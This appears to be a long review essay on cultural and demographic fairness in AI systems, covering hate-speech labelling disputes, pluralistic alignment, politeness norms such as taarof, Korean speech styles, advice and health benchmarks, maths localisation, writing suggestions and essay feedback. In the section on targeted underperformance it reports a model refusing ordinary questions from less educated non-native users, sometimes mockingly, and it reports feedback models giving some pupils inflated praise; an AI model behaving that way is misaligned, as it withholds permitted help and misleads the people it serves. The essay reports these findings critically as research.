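One view is that everybody should face the same rule. A shared rule protects people from arbitrary treatment, and they can learn it in advance and hold the platform to it. The counterpart in American discrimination law is *anticlassification*, the theory that decisions shouldn't sort people by group. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) discusses the tension between this theory and *antisubordination*, which opposes practices that keep a disadvantaged group down.

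However, somebody has to write the common rule. A system that copies group A's labels applies one rule to everyone, but it still leaves up half of what group B's members find hateful.

Treating all groups alike can also lead to plain mistakes. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, ask, for example, who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, a member of the Lakota tribe or a white American. They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, a difference between the groups matters to the answer, and in the other half it doesn't. They scored models in two ways:

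DiffAware = (correct answers where a difference matters) / (all questions where a difference matters)

CtxtAware = (correct answers where a difference matters) / (those answers + needless distinctions where none matters)

A model that gave 600 correct answers out of 1,000 and drew 200 needless distinctions would score 0.60 on DiffAware and 0.75 (600/800) on the second measure. Two 2024 models that scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests rarely scored above 0.75 on either measure. Prompts that told models to be unbiased lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. The older tests may have encouraged this, since 32 of the 37 that Wang and colleagues reviewed treat any difference between groups as bias.

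Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can recognise such differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier judgement. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, to decide whether a difference mattered before answering. This method produced the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. However, DiffAware doesn't penalise needless distinctions, so a high score alone doesn't prove good judgement.

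Defenders of a common rule can reply that such a rule can take context into account. "Remove slurs that attack people" is one rule, and it treats an insult and a joke among friends differently. They can also say that the answers to Wang and colleagues' questions are themselves contestable, and that half of the eight sets are explicitly about the United States. The first reply seems a good answer to the complaint that uniform rules ignore circumstances, but it doesn't help B, whose members disagree about what counts as an attack.

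A second view is that error rates should be equal when each group judges by its own standard. In the example, this turns out to be impossible for both kinds of error at once. Suppose the system removes a share *t* of hateful posts and a share *f* of acceptable ones, and that both shares are the same by either standard. Counted with A's labels, it removes 100t + 900f posts. Counted with B's, it removes 160t + 840f. These are the same posts, so:

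100t + 900f = 160t + 840f

This gives t = f, so the system would remove hateful posts no more often than acceptable ones, which makes it useless. The same happens whenever two communities find different numbers of posts hateful and one decision applies to both. A platform can equalise the misses by removing whatever either community finds hateful, or equalise the wrongful removals by removing only what both find hateful. It could also hide a post from B and show it to A, but that doesn't work well in a thread where both communities are talking.

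The idea of a group's own standard also has problems. A community might consider all mockery of its leaders hateful, and human rights limit how far a platform should accept that. Or the group may not have a standard at all. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women to label posts containing slurs that some members of their own group have reclaimed and use among themselves with pride or affection. There were three slurs, with 100 posts for each. Agreement within the groups ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 21 people completed the task, and they came from networks of AI researchers, so the exact figures may not generalise. But even this small and fairly similar set of people had no common standard for a system to copy.

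Evaluators can measure a model against each group's standards without promising to satisfy them. *Are you sure?* (Urbinati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 hate speech models separately with the labels of white women, white men, non-white women and non-white men. Some models predicted minority annotators' labels accurately but with low confidence. A single overall score wouldn't reveal this difference, which would matter on a platform that acts automatically only when the model is confident. Such measurements can show which groups the errors affect, but people still have to decide what to do about them.

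A third view is therefore that each group should have a say in setting the rule. *Jury Learning* (2022) offers a way to do this in software. A moderator chooses the make-up of a jury, such as how many members come from each group, and the system predicts how that jury would judge a post. This makes the choice of whose views count explicit, whereas a majority label depends on who happened to be in the pool of annotators.

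However, a group can be represented on the jury and still lose every dispute, as B does with ten jurors from A and two from B. With six from each, every disputed post ends in a tie, and the outcome depends on whether a tie means removal. Predicted votes are also a limited form of participation, since the people concerned never hear each other's reasons and can't change their minds. Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to work with affected communities and to question the balance of power between those communities and technologists, and simulating a jury doesn't do that by itself.

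The best reply is that a fair procedure can be worth having even for those who lose. B's members may accept a rule they voted against if they had a real chance to influence it and can reopen the question later. This view seems the most defensible of the three for posts on which communities sincerely disagree, though a platform would still need the error rates to tell whether one group always loses. It also takes more work, and a platform with hundreds of communities can't negotiate every rule with all of them.

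### When the system doesn't have to choose

Much of this difficulty comes from having to make a single decision. A chatbot can often avoid this, and recent work on *pluralistic alignment* explores how by trying to fit models to several value systems at once. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes training on a single set of human preferences as a "tyranny of the majority" that suppresses minority views.

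*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three objectives. Under Overton pluralism, the model presents the range of reasonable answers. Under steerable pluralism, it answers from a selected perspective. Under distributional pluralism, it gives different answers in the same proportions as a population does. The survey treats whose judgements define success as a separate question. They could be those of a whole population, a country or a smaller group.

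A chatbot asked whether a joke is offensive can explain that A's members mostly find it harmless and B's don't. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that this kind of openness is the purpose of pluralism, and that a model shouldn't hide a disagreement by agreeing with whoever is asking. A marking program has less freedom, but it could apply the essay conventions that a school has chosen. Moderation has the least freedom because a post either stays up or comes down, and a distributional system that removed it one time in five would be leaving the decision to chance.

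### Guessing a user's culture

A system that adapts to different groups needs data on each user's group. Users seldom provide this, so developers may be tempted to infer it from a name, a language or a location.

Barocas and Selbst describe a similar problem in hiring. A company called Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of whether an employee would leave. It dropped the measure because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, so distance could stand in for race. That was an unwanted side effect, whereas a chatbot that infers culture from location uses location as a stand-in by design.

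Such guesses can be right on average and still treat people unfairly. Suppose 80% of people with a certain surname don't drink alcohol, and a chatbot leaves wine out of every menu it plans for them. One in five of these users gets menus without wine because of a stereotype that doesn't fit them, and may never find out why. Wang and colleagues warn that needless distinctions also make group differences seem fixed and legitimate. When they prompted models to pay more attention to differences, DiffAware scores improved but CtxtAware scores got worse, meaning the models also drew more distinctions where none belonged.

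Even a correct guess about whether an author belongs to a group may do little to help annotators agree on what to do with a post. In the study by Chance and colleagues, annotators judged each post twice, once assuming its author belonged to the group and once assuming the author didn't. Their agreement on whether to report it was 0.18 and 0.15, respectively.

A model that doesn't guess a user's culture falls back on its mostly American defaults, so not guessing isn't neutral either. Information about the user's situation clearly helps, as Arif and colleagues found when they named the country. It is safer to take that information from the request than from the person's apparent identity. For example, a user's mention of a birthday party in Jakarta is a good reason to bring up Indonesian customs, and a much stronger one than an Indonesian surname.

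The textbook chapter makes a comparison with hiring firefighters, where an employer could exclude women on the assumption that they are weaker or could give every applicant a fitness test. A chatbot's equivalent of the test would be to ask the user. It can also offer alternatives, as translation software does. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" doesn't specify a gender, so the software can show both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" and let the user pick.

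## What goes wrong in conversation?

A chatbot that can't tell where a user is could ask, but many models answer without asking. In *LoCar*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models as Korean in-car assistants and included some requests too vague to act on. By a fairly strict standard, the models asked a suitable follow-up question for 58% of the vague requests about navigation and 51% of those about the car itself. Much higher rates are possible, since GPT-5.1 reached 84% and 92%.

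When a model responds without first getting details about the user, it relies on its default assumptions. The resulting mistakes range from a wrong verb ending to advice for the wrong country. Almost all the evidence comes from tests with invented users, and researchers know much less about how these mistakes affect real people.

### Polite words taken literally

At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time" but still expect the fare. This is *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they may not mean, refuse things they want and play down compliments. The passenger is expected to insist on paying. Thanking the driver and leaving without paying would be polite in many countries, but not in Iran.

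Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, tested models on 450 role-play scenarios of this kind, all reviewed by five native Persian speakers. About 70% call for taarof, and the rest test whether a model drops it when it isn't appropriate. For example, an employee should at first decline a boss's offer of coffee, but a CEO should accept a traditional tea that an employee has brought to a meeting, because refusing could seem disrespectful. The model plays one of the two people and writes the next line. GPT-4 compared each line with the expected behaviour, and its judgments matched human judgments on 94% of a sample of 50.

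The five models, all from 2024 or earlier, are GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 tuned on Persian text. For comparison, 33 people answered 30 of the scenarios: 11 native speakers, 11 heritage speakers (who typically learn a language at home in another country) and 11 non-Iranians.

| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
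| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as the non-Iranians. Their high scores in scenarios where taarof is out of place are probably weak evidence that they know much about Iran, since anyone who takes words at face value will get most of those scenarios right. General politeness didn't help much. An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations.

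Translating the scenarios into Persian raised GPT-4o's score by 33 percentage points and DeepSeek V3's from 36.6% to 68.6%. The English versions were already explicitly set in Iran, and removing that detail hardly affected the three larger models. These models had evidently learned much of the custom but applied it more often when the scenarios were in Persian. Naming the country helped the two smaller models, which fits what Arif and colleagues found with small models.

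Some replies relied on stereotypes. When a female coworker offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o declined, saying that sharing food was inappropriate "given our genders". Taarof has no such rule in this situation. In scenarios that differed only in gender, GPT-4o met expectations 43.6% of the time when replying to a woman and 30.9% when replying to a man.

Sadr and colleagues also tried to teach taarof to Llama 3, using 345 scenarios for training and the other 105 for testing. Before training, the model scored 37.2% on the test scenarios that call for taarof, and adding twelve examples to the prompt raised this to 57.6%. Supervised fine-tuning did little better, at 59.0%, but preference optimisation reached 79.5%, close to the native speakers' score. The model didn't start to use taarof everywhere, as its score on the scenarios that don't call for it rose from 63.0% to 70.4%, though this was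 only two more correct answers out of 27.

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that a single ritual is too narrow a basis for assessing alignment with a culture. This is a fair warning against treating the scores as a measure of how well models know Iran. Users also rarely ask a chatbot to play a taxi passenger. A more realistic case is someone who asks how to answer an invitation from Iranian in-laws, where taking the words literally could cause embarrassment.

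### Formality and directness

Korean speakers show their relationship with the listener through verb endings. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026), a paper on customer service for a banking app, lists six speech styles. Four are formal and depend on the social positions of the speaker and listener, and two are for people on closer terms. For example, the verb "do" becomes *hamnida* in the formal polite style (*hapsyo*), *haeyo* in the informal polite style (also called *haeyo*), and *hae* in the casual style.

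Jeong and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST and the carmaker BMW told each model which of these three styles to use. A reply failed if even one sentence had the wrong ending, so an assistant that warned about low fuel in *hapsyo* and then suggested a petrol station in *haeyo* would fail. On average, the models succeeded 87% of the time with *hae*, 66% with *hapsyo* and 55% with *haeyo*. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most consistent, scoring at least 82% on each style. The Korean model EXAONE-4.0.1 scored 77% on *hapsyo* but only 34% on *haeyo*.

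Models often mixed up *hapsyo* and *haeyo*, which are both polite, so many of these errors would sound inconsistent rather than rude. That inconsistency may matter more to a carmaker than to a driver. The same confusion makes formality harder to measure. When language models judged which style a reply used, they agreed with human annotators only 69% of the time. Agreement rose to 94% after the researchers added a simple automatic check of the verb endings. Studies that rely on a model alone to judge Korean formality may therefore contain many errors.

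Directness is harder to check because no verb ending marks it. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, compared two ways of getting advice suited to a particular language. In one example, a user complains that her boyfriend always says "I didn't mean to" when she criticises him. GPT-5.5 first answered in Korean, and the researchers translated the reply into English. It suggested gentle wording for her to tell him that the feedback was meant to "help make our relationship better". When the model then answered in English as a "native Korean speaker", its suggested wording included "I need you to acknowledge that instead of defending yourself".

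The full study used 600 questions from a public advice forum, eight models and 13 languages. When the models answered in English as an imagined native speaker of another language, their answers were generally more direct and less concrete than when they answered in that language. The persona also made them choose confrontation more often when they had to pick a course of action. Won and Hu didn't compare the answers with what real speakers would say, so the gentler Korean version isn't necessarily better. But the results show that telling a model to answer like a Korean doesn't have the same effect as asking it in Korean.

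### Advice that assumes a different family

Tactful advice can still rest on the wrong assumptions about how families work. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, including whether to accept an arranged marriage and whether the eldest child should move abroad. Most prompts named one of ten countries as the user's home, used its language, or did both. On marriage and women's careers, the models strongly favoured personal choice, with advice such as "you are not obligated to stay".

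Two other models rated how individualist each answer was on a scale from 1 to 5. The study then subtracted the country's average answer to a related World Values Survey question, converted to the same scale:

gap = rating of the advice − survey average

If the advice to an Indian woman about working after marriage scores 3.9 and the survey average is 2.08, the gap is 1.82. The mean gap across all 840 answers was 0.76, so the advice was on average more individualist than local opinion. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85. Japan was the only country with a negative gap (−0.43), which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes of Japan as a group-oriented society. When users asked whether to challenge a manager, the models were slightly more deferential than expected from the surveys.

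The exact sizes of these gaps are doubtful because they compare a rating of how individualist some advice sounds with an average opinion on divorce, and a 3 on one scale needn't correspond to a 3 on the other. This could also affect the Japanese result. If a model gave everyone identical advice, the gap would automatically be largest where the survey answers were least individualist.

Matching the national average isn't always the right aim either, since a woman who asks about an arranged marriage may disagree with her family. Good advice could support her refusal while taking seriously what she might lose, such as her housing if she depends on her parents for it. Advice that treats the marriage as a purely private choice would overlook those consequences.

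Models can also look cautious compared with people who give advice online. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) found that members of online communities often gave people in bad relationships explicit permission to go ("you can leave"). Models were more likely to tell them they deserved respect and then suggest an open conversation or couples counselling, which assumes that the relationship will continue. Whether a model seems too individualist therefore depends partly on whom researchers compare it with.

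Health advice raises similar problems. If a user mentioned in an earlier chat that she defers to her elders and later asks about a treatment, a fitting answer might suggest how to discuss it with them. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use such hints. It gives each of 60 personas from six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Maori, Nepali and Vietnamese) a history of 18 conversations. The personas never state their background, but their manner and remarks reveal which customs they follow. Each persona then asks 52 health questions based on real ones from online forums.

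The personas don't all follow their culture's customs. The researchers randomly decided whether each persona held each cultural value, scoring +1 for yes and −1 for no, and averaged the scores of the values behind each custom. A persona follows the custom if the average is positive, avoids it if the average is negative, and is neutral if the average is zero. A model can therefore fail by ignoring a custom the persona follows or by assuming the persona follows one when it doesn't.

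With the chat history available, GPT-5.2 met 51.7% of the requirements for customs that a persona avoided, but only 6.5% of those for customs that a persona followed. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two rates, which stays low unless both are high:

2 × 0.065 × 0.517 / (0.065 + 0.517) ≈ 0.12

Most of the higher figure came from GPT-5.2's defaults, since the model met 47.3% of the requirements for avoided customs without any history. Missing the hints was only part of the problem. Even when the prompt listed the persona's preferences outright, the model met only 22.2% of the requirements for followed customs.

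The test may be too demanding, however, because a short answer to a medical question can't always accommodate several customs at once, and a good doctor might not try. GPT-5.2 also both wrote the requirements and judged the answers. On a sample of 50, it agreed with one human annotator only 64% of the time and with another only 62%, while the two annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time. The test's exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the difference between following and avoiding customs is large and appeared in nearly all the models' results.

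### Shared and mixed languages

When countries share a language, a model may answer for the wrong country. An Egyptian user who asked a chatbot in English for the average cost of a wedding got an estimate unrelated to Egyptian prices. This example comes from a survey by Cohere, which sells multilingual models. Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) also cites earlier research showing that models tend to associate French mainly with France. A user in Dakar who asks in French how to renew an identity card could therefore get the procedure for France.

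On legal questions, this kind of mistake can make an otherwise good answer useless. If a tenant in Lagos asks how much notice a landlord must give, the correct rule for California doesn't help. Respondents to the survey said that AI lacked cultural awareness on legal and government matters, among others, but Cohere didn't check the answers they had received.

Models may also serve speakers of smaller languages and dialects poorly, for instance by replying in a larger neighbouring language. According to research that Cohere cites, models sometimes reply in Bengali to a prompt in Assamese, another language of eastern India. One respondent asked in Kajkavian, a Croatian dialect, whether tram eleven was running ("jel jedanaestica vozi") and could not get an answer. They had no trouble asking in English about a Toronto subway line by any of its nicknames.

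Many people also mix languages within a sentence. An Indian office worker might type "Boss ko kaise bolun ki I need leave for my cousin's shaadi?", which asks how to tell the boss about needing leave for a cousin's wedding. A model could understand every word and still draft the message in Hindi that is too formal for that office. It might also suggest taking one day off for a wedding that lasts several. Survey respondents who use Hindi or Punjabi reported that AI often misses the context in mixed text, which makes its replies sound unnatural or even impolite. These are users' impressions, and the survey doesn't show how often such failures happen.

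### Answers that depend on who seems to be asking

A model may also give a worse answer because of what it has been told about the user. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested this with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. The models answered 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from a set of science exam questions and 817 from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Each question followed a short biography of the user, and the biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin. As a control, the models also answered the questions without a biography.

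On TruthfulQA, Claude, GPT-4 and Llama 3 were all significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English, and the drop was largest for users who were both. Country alone mattered less. Among highly educated users, Claude was less accurate for Iranians, but GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences between Americans, Iranians and Chinese.

Claude also refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% for the control. In one refusal, it said the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Condescending or mocking language appeared in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, and in under 1% of those to highly educated ones. Claude also declined to answer some less educated users from Iran or Russia on subjects such as anatomy, nuclear power and the September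 11 attacks, though it could answer the same questions for other users. The other two models refused these users no more often than the control.

The setup was artificial because people rarely give a biography before asking a science question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that the AI-written biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. But chatbots with a memory feature accumulate information about their users, so the experiment is closer to real use than it might seem.

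These results come from models more than two years old. More recent evidence suggests that refusals have become rare, at least for medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) counted explicit refusals in nine languages and found none from Gemini 3 Flash and a 0.06% rate for GPT-5.4. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time overall and 2% of the time in Zulu. However, the study varied the language and didn't describe the user, so it can't show whether newer models still treat people differently based on their background.

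The way people write also affects the answers they get. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests that Chinese users had made to chatbots, mostly for help with writing, and had a model translate each one into English at several levels of fluency. The levels ran from 1 to 4 on five aspects of writing: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation). Thirty-four open-weight models then answered the same sample of 5,000 prompts.

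The models mostly didn't copy spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but when a prompt was poorly organised or had a limited vocabulary, the answer tended to have the same weakness. Users who want help with their English may therefore get less polished text than fluent speakers do. For the aspects of fluency that the researchers kept in their analysis, each one-level improvement raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Going from the lowest to the highest level on one aspect would add 0.12 to 0.42 points, compared with about 0.21 points for using a model ten times larger.

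Missing details explain part of this. A prompt with a low content score is vague, and any assistant would find it harder to answer. But mechanics also made a relatively large difference, and punctuation shouldn't affect the quality of advice much. The prompts also came from a model imitating weak English, and real learners may make different mistakes. Zhou and colleagues studied only the first answer, which users can often improve by asking again, but less fluent users would have to do this more often and may find it harder.

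### Switching to English

Many people use English with AI to avoid weak answers in their own language. In Cohere's survey, 83% of respondents had a main language other than English. Of these, 89.5% said they switched away from that language when using AI, mainly because they expected better and more accurate answers.

This figure probably can't be generalised. Only 81 people responded, so it represents about 60 of them. They volunteered through social media and research networks, and most spoke fluent English. Half worked in technology or engineering, where they mainly used AI for programming, and English is a natural choice for that anywhere. Cohere also has a commercial interest in showing that language support matters. The survey is good evidence that switching happens, but not of how common it is among people who do other kinds of work or speak less English.

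Switching languages can also change the advice a model gives. In *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly different*, Dolan (2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* which found that models gave more individualistic answers in English and more relationship-focused ones in Chinese. *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs* (2025) questions how stable such tendencies are and reruns the comparison with a wider range of test items.

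The direction of the change seems to depend on the model. When Jeripity Venkata named the user's country in every prompt and changed only the language, Claude's advice was slightly more individualist in English, Gemini's was slightly less so, and GPT-5.4's showed no significant difference. The shifts for Claude and Gemini were about 0.14 points on the five-point scale. XL-SafetyBench found no average effect of language on whether models noticed local customs. A model might handle taarof much less well when an Iranian user switches to English, but the available results don't support a general rule that advice fits a culture better in the local language.

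### What happens to real users

The tests so far show how models behave, but none measured harm to users. Surveys ask people directly, but mostly about their impressions. In Cohere's survey, 63% said that AI had violated their cultural norms at least once. A violation could be anything from the wrong German pronoun to an insulting remark about someone's religion, and respondents didn't have to say which model was responsible. In addition, 67% agreed at least moderately that AI would marginalise their culture or reduce it to stereotypes, but this includes everyone who chose the midpoint of the scale.

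A poor cultural fit might do real damage in emotional support. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared models' emotional responses with American, Mexican and Chilean norms, and warns that a support tool that always expresses a lot of warmth and closeness could seem intrusive to people who expect more reserve. This is a prediction from a test, and the passage offers no evidence that any patient or user was put off.

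*From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) has much better data on who uses chatbots this way. The survey covered 4,641 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and the Netherlands. On average, 28.9% had used a chatbot for emotional support, ranging from about 20% in several countries to 59% in the United Kingdom. Nearly half of these users wanted help with stress or anxiety.

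British and American users had the most favourable views, even after the researchers accounted for differences in age, education, religion and social status. Better cultural fit could be one reason, but the survey didn't test this. Country explained only 4% to 6% of the variation in people's views. All seven countries are Western, and the survey asked people about trust and perceived benefits, not changes in their mental health, so it can't show whether cultural mismatches hurt people.

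The best evidence of a practical effect comes from creative work. In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied people working with ChatGPT, an American model, or ErnieBot, a Chinese one. In an experiment, users whose cultural background matched the model's came up with more useful solutions to local problems, but not more novel ones. The match didn't help with global problems. The researchers attribute the benefit to *flow*, a state of absorbed concentration. A field study based on reports from employees and their supervisors gave the same results.

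It is less certain why the match helps. Tan and colleagues found that Chinese and American models largely reflected the values of their own countries, but Nguyen and Ahmad placed even Chinese-developed models on the self-expression side of the cultural map. Users' beliefs about a model may matter as well as its answers. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* reported on interviews with 20 Chinese people, 17 of whom strongly preferred Chinese-made tools, rarely for technical reasons. One said of a local AI, "I trust it more". A Chinese employee might therefore do better work with ErnieBot because its suggestions suit the task, or because she feels more comfortable using it. Testing the same model under a Chinese and an American brand name could help separate these explanations.

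## What goes wrong in teaching and marking?

Pupils mostly have to use whatever AI their school has bought, while adults who distrust one chatbot can often switch to another. A wrong mark or an accusation of cheating can also stay on a pupil's record. Amina, an invented pupil, is fifteen, lives in Karachi and goes to a school that teaches in English. One AI program might set her maths problems, suggest wording for her essays, comment on her drafts and mark them, and another might check whether she wrote them herself. Cultural failures seem to do little damage in maths exercises but could do much more in the other uses. Most studies of these failures used stored texts, so they can't show what happens to real pupils.

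### Maths problems in an unfamiliar setting

*Lost in Cultural Translation* (Karim, Karim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do worse on school problems when the setting is unfamiliar. The researchers started with GSM8K, a standard set of English word problems that mostly feature American names and dollars. GPT-4o identified the names, foods, currencies and other cultural details in 1,198 problems, and the researchers corrected its work. A script then replaced these details with ones from Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia or Suriname, but kept the numbers the same.

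In one problem, Lisa sells three and a half boxes of chocolate bars and Peter sells four and a half. Together they sell 64 bars, and the question is how many bars are in a box. In the Pakistani version, Momna Janjua and Yusra Shah sell *sai bhaji*. The answer to both is 64 / 8 = 8.

Fourteen models tried each problem three times, and a problem counted as solved only if all three answers were right. The drops below are in percentage points, and the averages cover the six countries.

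| Model | Solved, original (%) | Average drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 0.7 | 1.1 (Pakistan) |
| Mistral Saba | 87 | 0.8 | 1.3 (Moldova) |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 1.3 | 2.0 (Pakistan) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82 | 1.7 | 2.1 (Somalia, Suriname) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 91 | 1.8 | 2.7 (Pakistan) |
| Phi-4 | 91 | 2.0 | 3.1 (Somalia) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 83 | 2.1 | 2.8 (Haiti) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92 | 2.2 | 3.0 (Solomon Islands) |
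| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94 | 2.3 | 2.9 (Pakistan) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 86 | 2.5 | 3.2 (Suriname) |
| Phi-3 Medium | 77 | 2.8 | 6.3 (Solomon Islands) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91 | 3.2 | 3.8 (Moldova) |
| Mistral Large | 92 | 3.2 | 4.6 (Somalia) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 4.5 | 5.9 (Somalia) |

Every model did worse on every country's version, though for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Saba most of the differences were too small to rule out chance. *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* (2025) used a similar method with six models and African, Indian, Chinese, Korean and Japanese settings, and also found consistent drops in performance.

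It is less clear that culture causes them. Karim and colleagues accept that the models have probably seen GSM8K in training. If so, even changing Lisa to another American name could make the problems harder, and the study doesn't test this. Some of the replacements were also odd. One problem has someone selling boxes of sai bhaji, a spinach and lentil dish, door to door, which people don't normally do. In some Pakistani problems, the script replaced "wife" with *jija*, which means a sister's husband and could change the sense of the problem.

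Mistral Saba's results don't clearly support the cultural explanation. Its training included Middle Eastern and South Asian data, and it lost only 0.3 points on the Pakistani problems, but it lost equally little on the Haitian ones. Few mistakes were obviously cultural. Misunderstood family relationships made up 4.5% of all errors, and mistakes with units or currency made up 4.0%. For example, some models treated 0.1 Haitian gourdes as 1 gourde.

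A drop of two points means about one more unsolved problem in every 50. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones are much better at maths, so the gap has probably narrowed. Amina is more likely to notice when a model writes a problem badly for her. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) distinguishes translating a problem, which changes its language, from localising it, which also changes the names, foods, currency and customs. It cites earlier research in which models writing for Arab settings added references to alcohol. A pupil could still solve such a problem, but it might distract or offend her.

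### Subjects that assume Western knowledge

Other subjects depend more on culture. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and developers often translate it to test models in other languages. For *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), about 200 annotators checked 2,850 of the English questions, 50 per subject, and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect.

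Most of that knowledge was Western. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture labels, and South Asian culture, the next largest group, for only 4%. North America accounted for 64.5% of the region labels and Europe for 20.4%. Such knowledge was needed for 68% of questions in the humanities, compared with about 3% in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The stated basis for judgments in the questions on moral scenarios is "moral standards in the US".

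A school in Pakistan might choose an AI tutor by its score on a translated test. The score may reasonably reflect the tutor's knowledge of physics, but a high score in history may mostly reflect knowledge of American history. Singh and colleagues found that the ranking of 14 models changed more on culturally sensitive questions than on the others, so the choice of questions could affect which tutor looks best.

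### Suggestions that change an essay

Pupils have more room to write about their own lives in essays than in maths problems, and an AI writing tool can change what they say. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through an online work platform. Each participant wrote four short texts in English, one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept one by pressing a key.

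The first food that GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Most Indian participants ignored these suggestions. The share who wrote about Christmas was 12.5% without AI and 13.9% with it. The suggestions had a clearer effect on how participants described their own customs. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who used the suggestions, also mentioned lamps but used phrases such as "a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which could also describe Christmas.

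The researchers measured the similarity of two texts by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, the average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. To find out whose writing had changed to become more like the other's, they compared AI-assisted texts from one country with unassisted texts from the other. AI brought the Indians' writing closer to the Americans' unassisted writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans' writing closer to the Indians' by 0.12.

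A simple classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart also fell, from 90.6% to 83.5%. For the emails, which don't mention festivals or food, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Better grammar doesn't seem to be the reason, because the suggestions didn't significantly reduce grammatical errors in the Indian texts.

The evidence that AI suggestions make writing more uniform is fairly good, but the evidence that they make it more American is weaker. The suggestions also made texts more alike within each country, and the difference between 0.22 and 0.12 is small. The similarity tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as separate observations, although the study has only 472 texts, so their results look more certain than they are. The participants were paid adults, and most had degrees.

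The amount of help may matter as much as its style for someone still learning to write. GPT-4o wrote about 53% of the characters in the Indian writers' AI-assisted texts, compared with 42% in the Americans' texts. Each accepted suggestion also saved the Indian writers less time, perhaps because they had to edit the suggestions more often. If Amina relied on such a tool as much as they did, she would get much less practice at describing her festivals in her own words.

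### Feedback that depends on who the pupil is

A model's comments on a finished draft can change with what it is told about the pupil who wrote it. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14. They then had the models comment on the same essays with a sentence added about the pupil, for instance that she was Hispanic or was officially designated an English language learner. Since only that sentence was new, any systematic change in the comments came from it.

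When the prompt described the pupil as an English learner, the models wrote more about spelling, verbs and vocabulary and less about evidence, claims and counterarguments. Calling the pupil Hispanic had a similar effect, although being Hispanic doesn't indicate how well someone knows English. The models gave pupils described as Black more praise, including the word "powerful", and fewer corrections. When pupils were described as white, the models focused their comments on evidence and the structure of the argument.

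Extra praise can hold a pupil back as well. If a model generates feedback praising Amina's essay as powerful without mentioning that her main claim lacks evidence, she may feel encouraged but won't learn how to improve it.

To measure these changes, the researchers found the 20 words that most distinguished the comments for each description. They calculated how often those words appeared, leaving out common words and words specific to the essay topic. For English learners, their frequency rose from 4.9% to about 8.7%. Some increase was certain because the researchers had chosen the words that most distinguished the comments, so only its size is informative.

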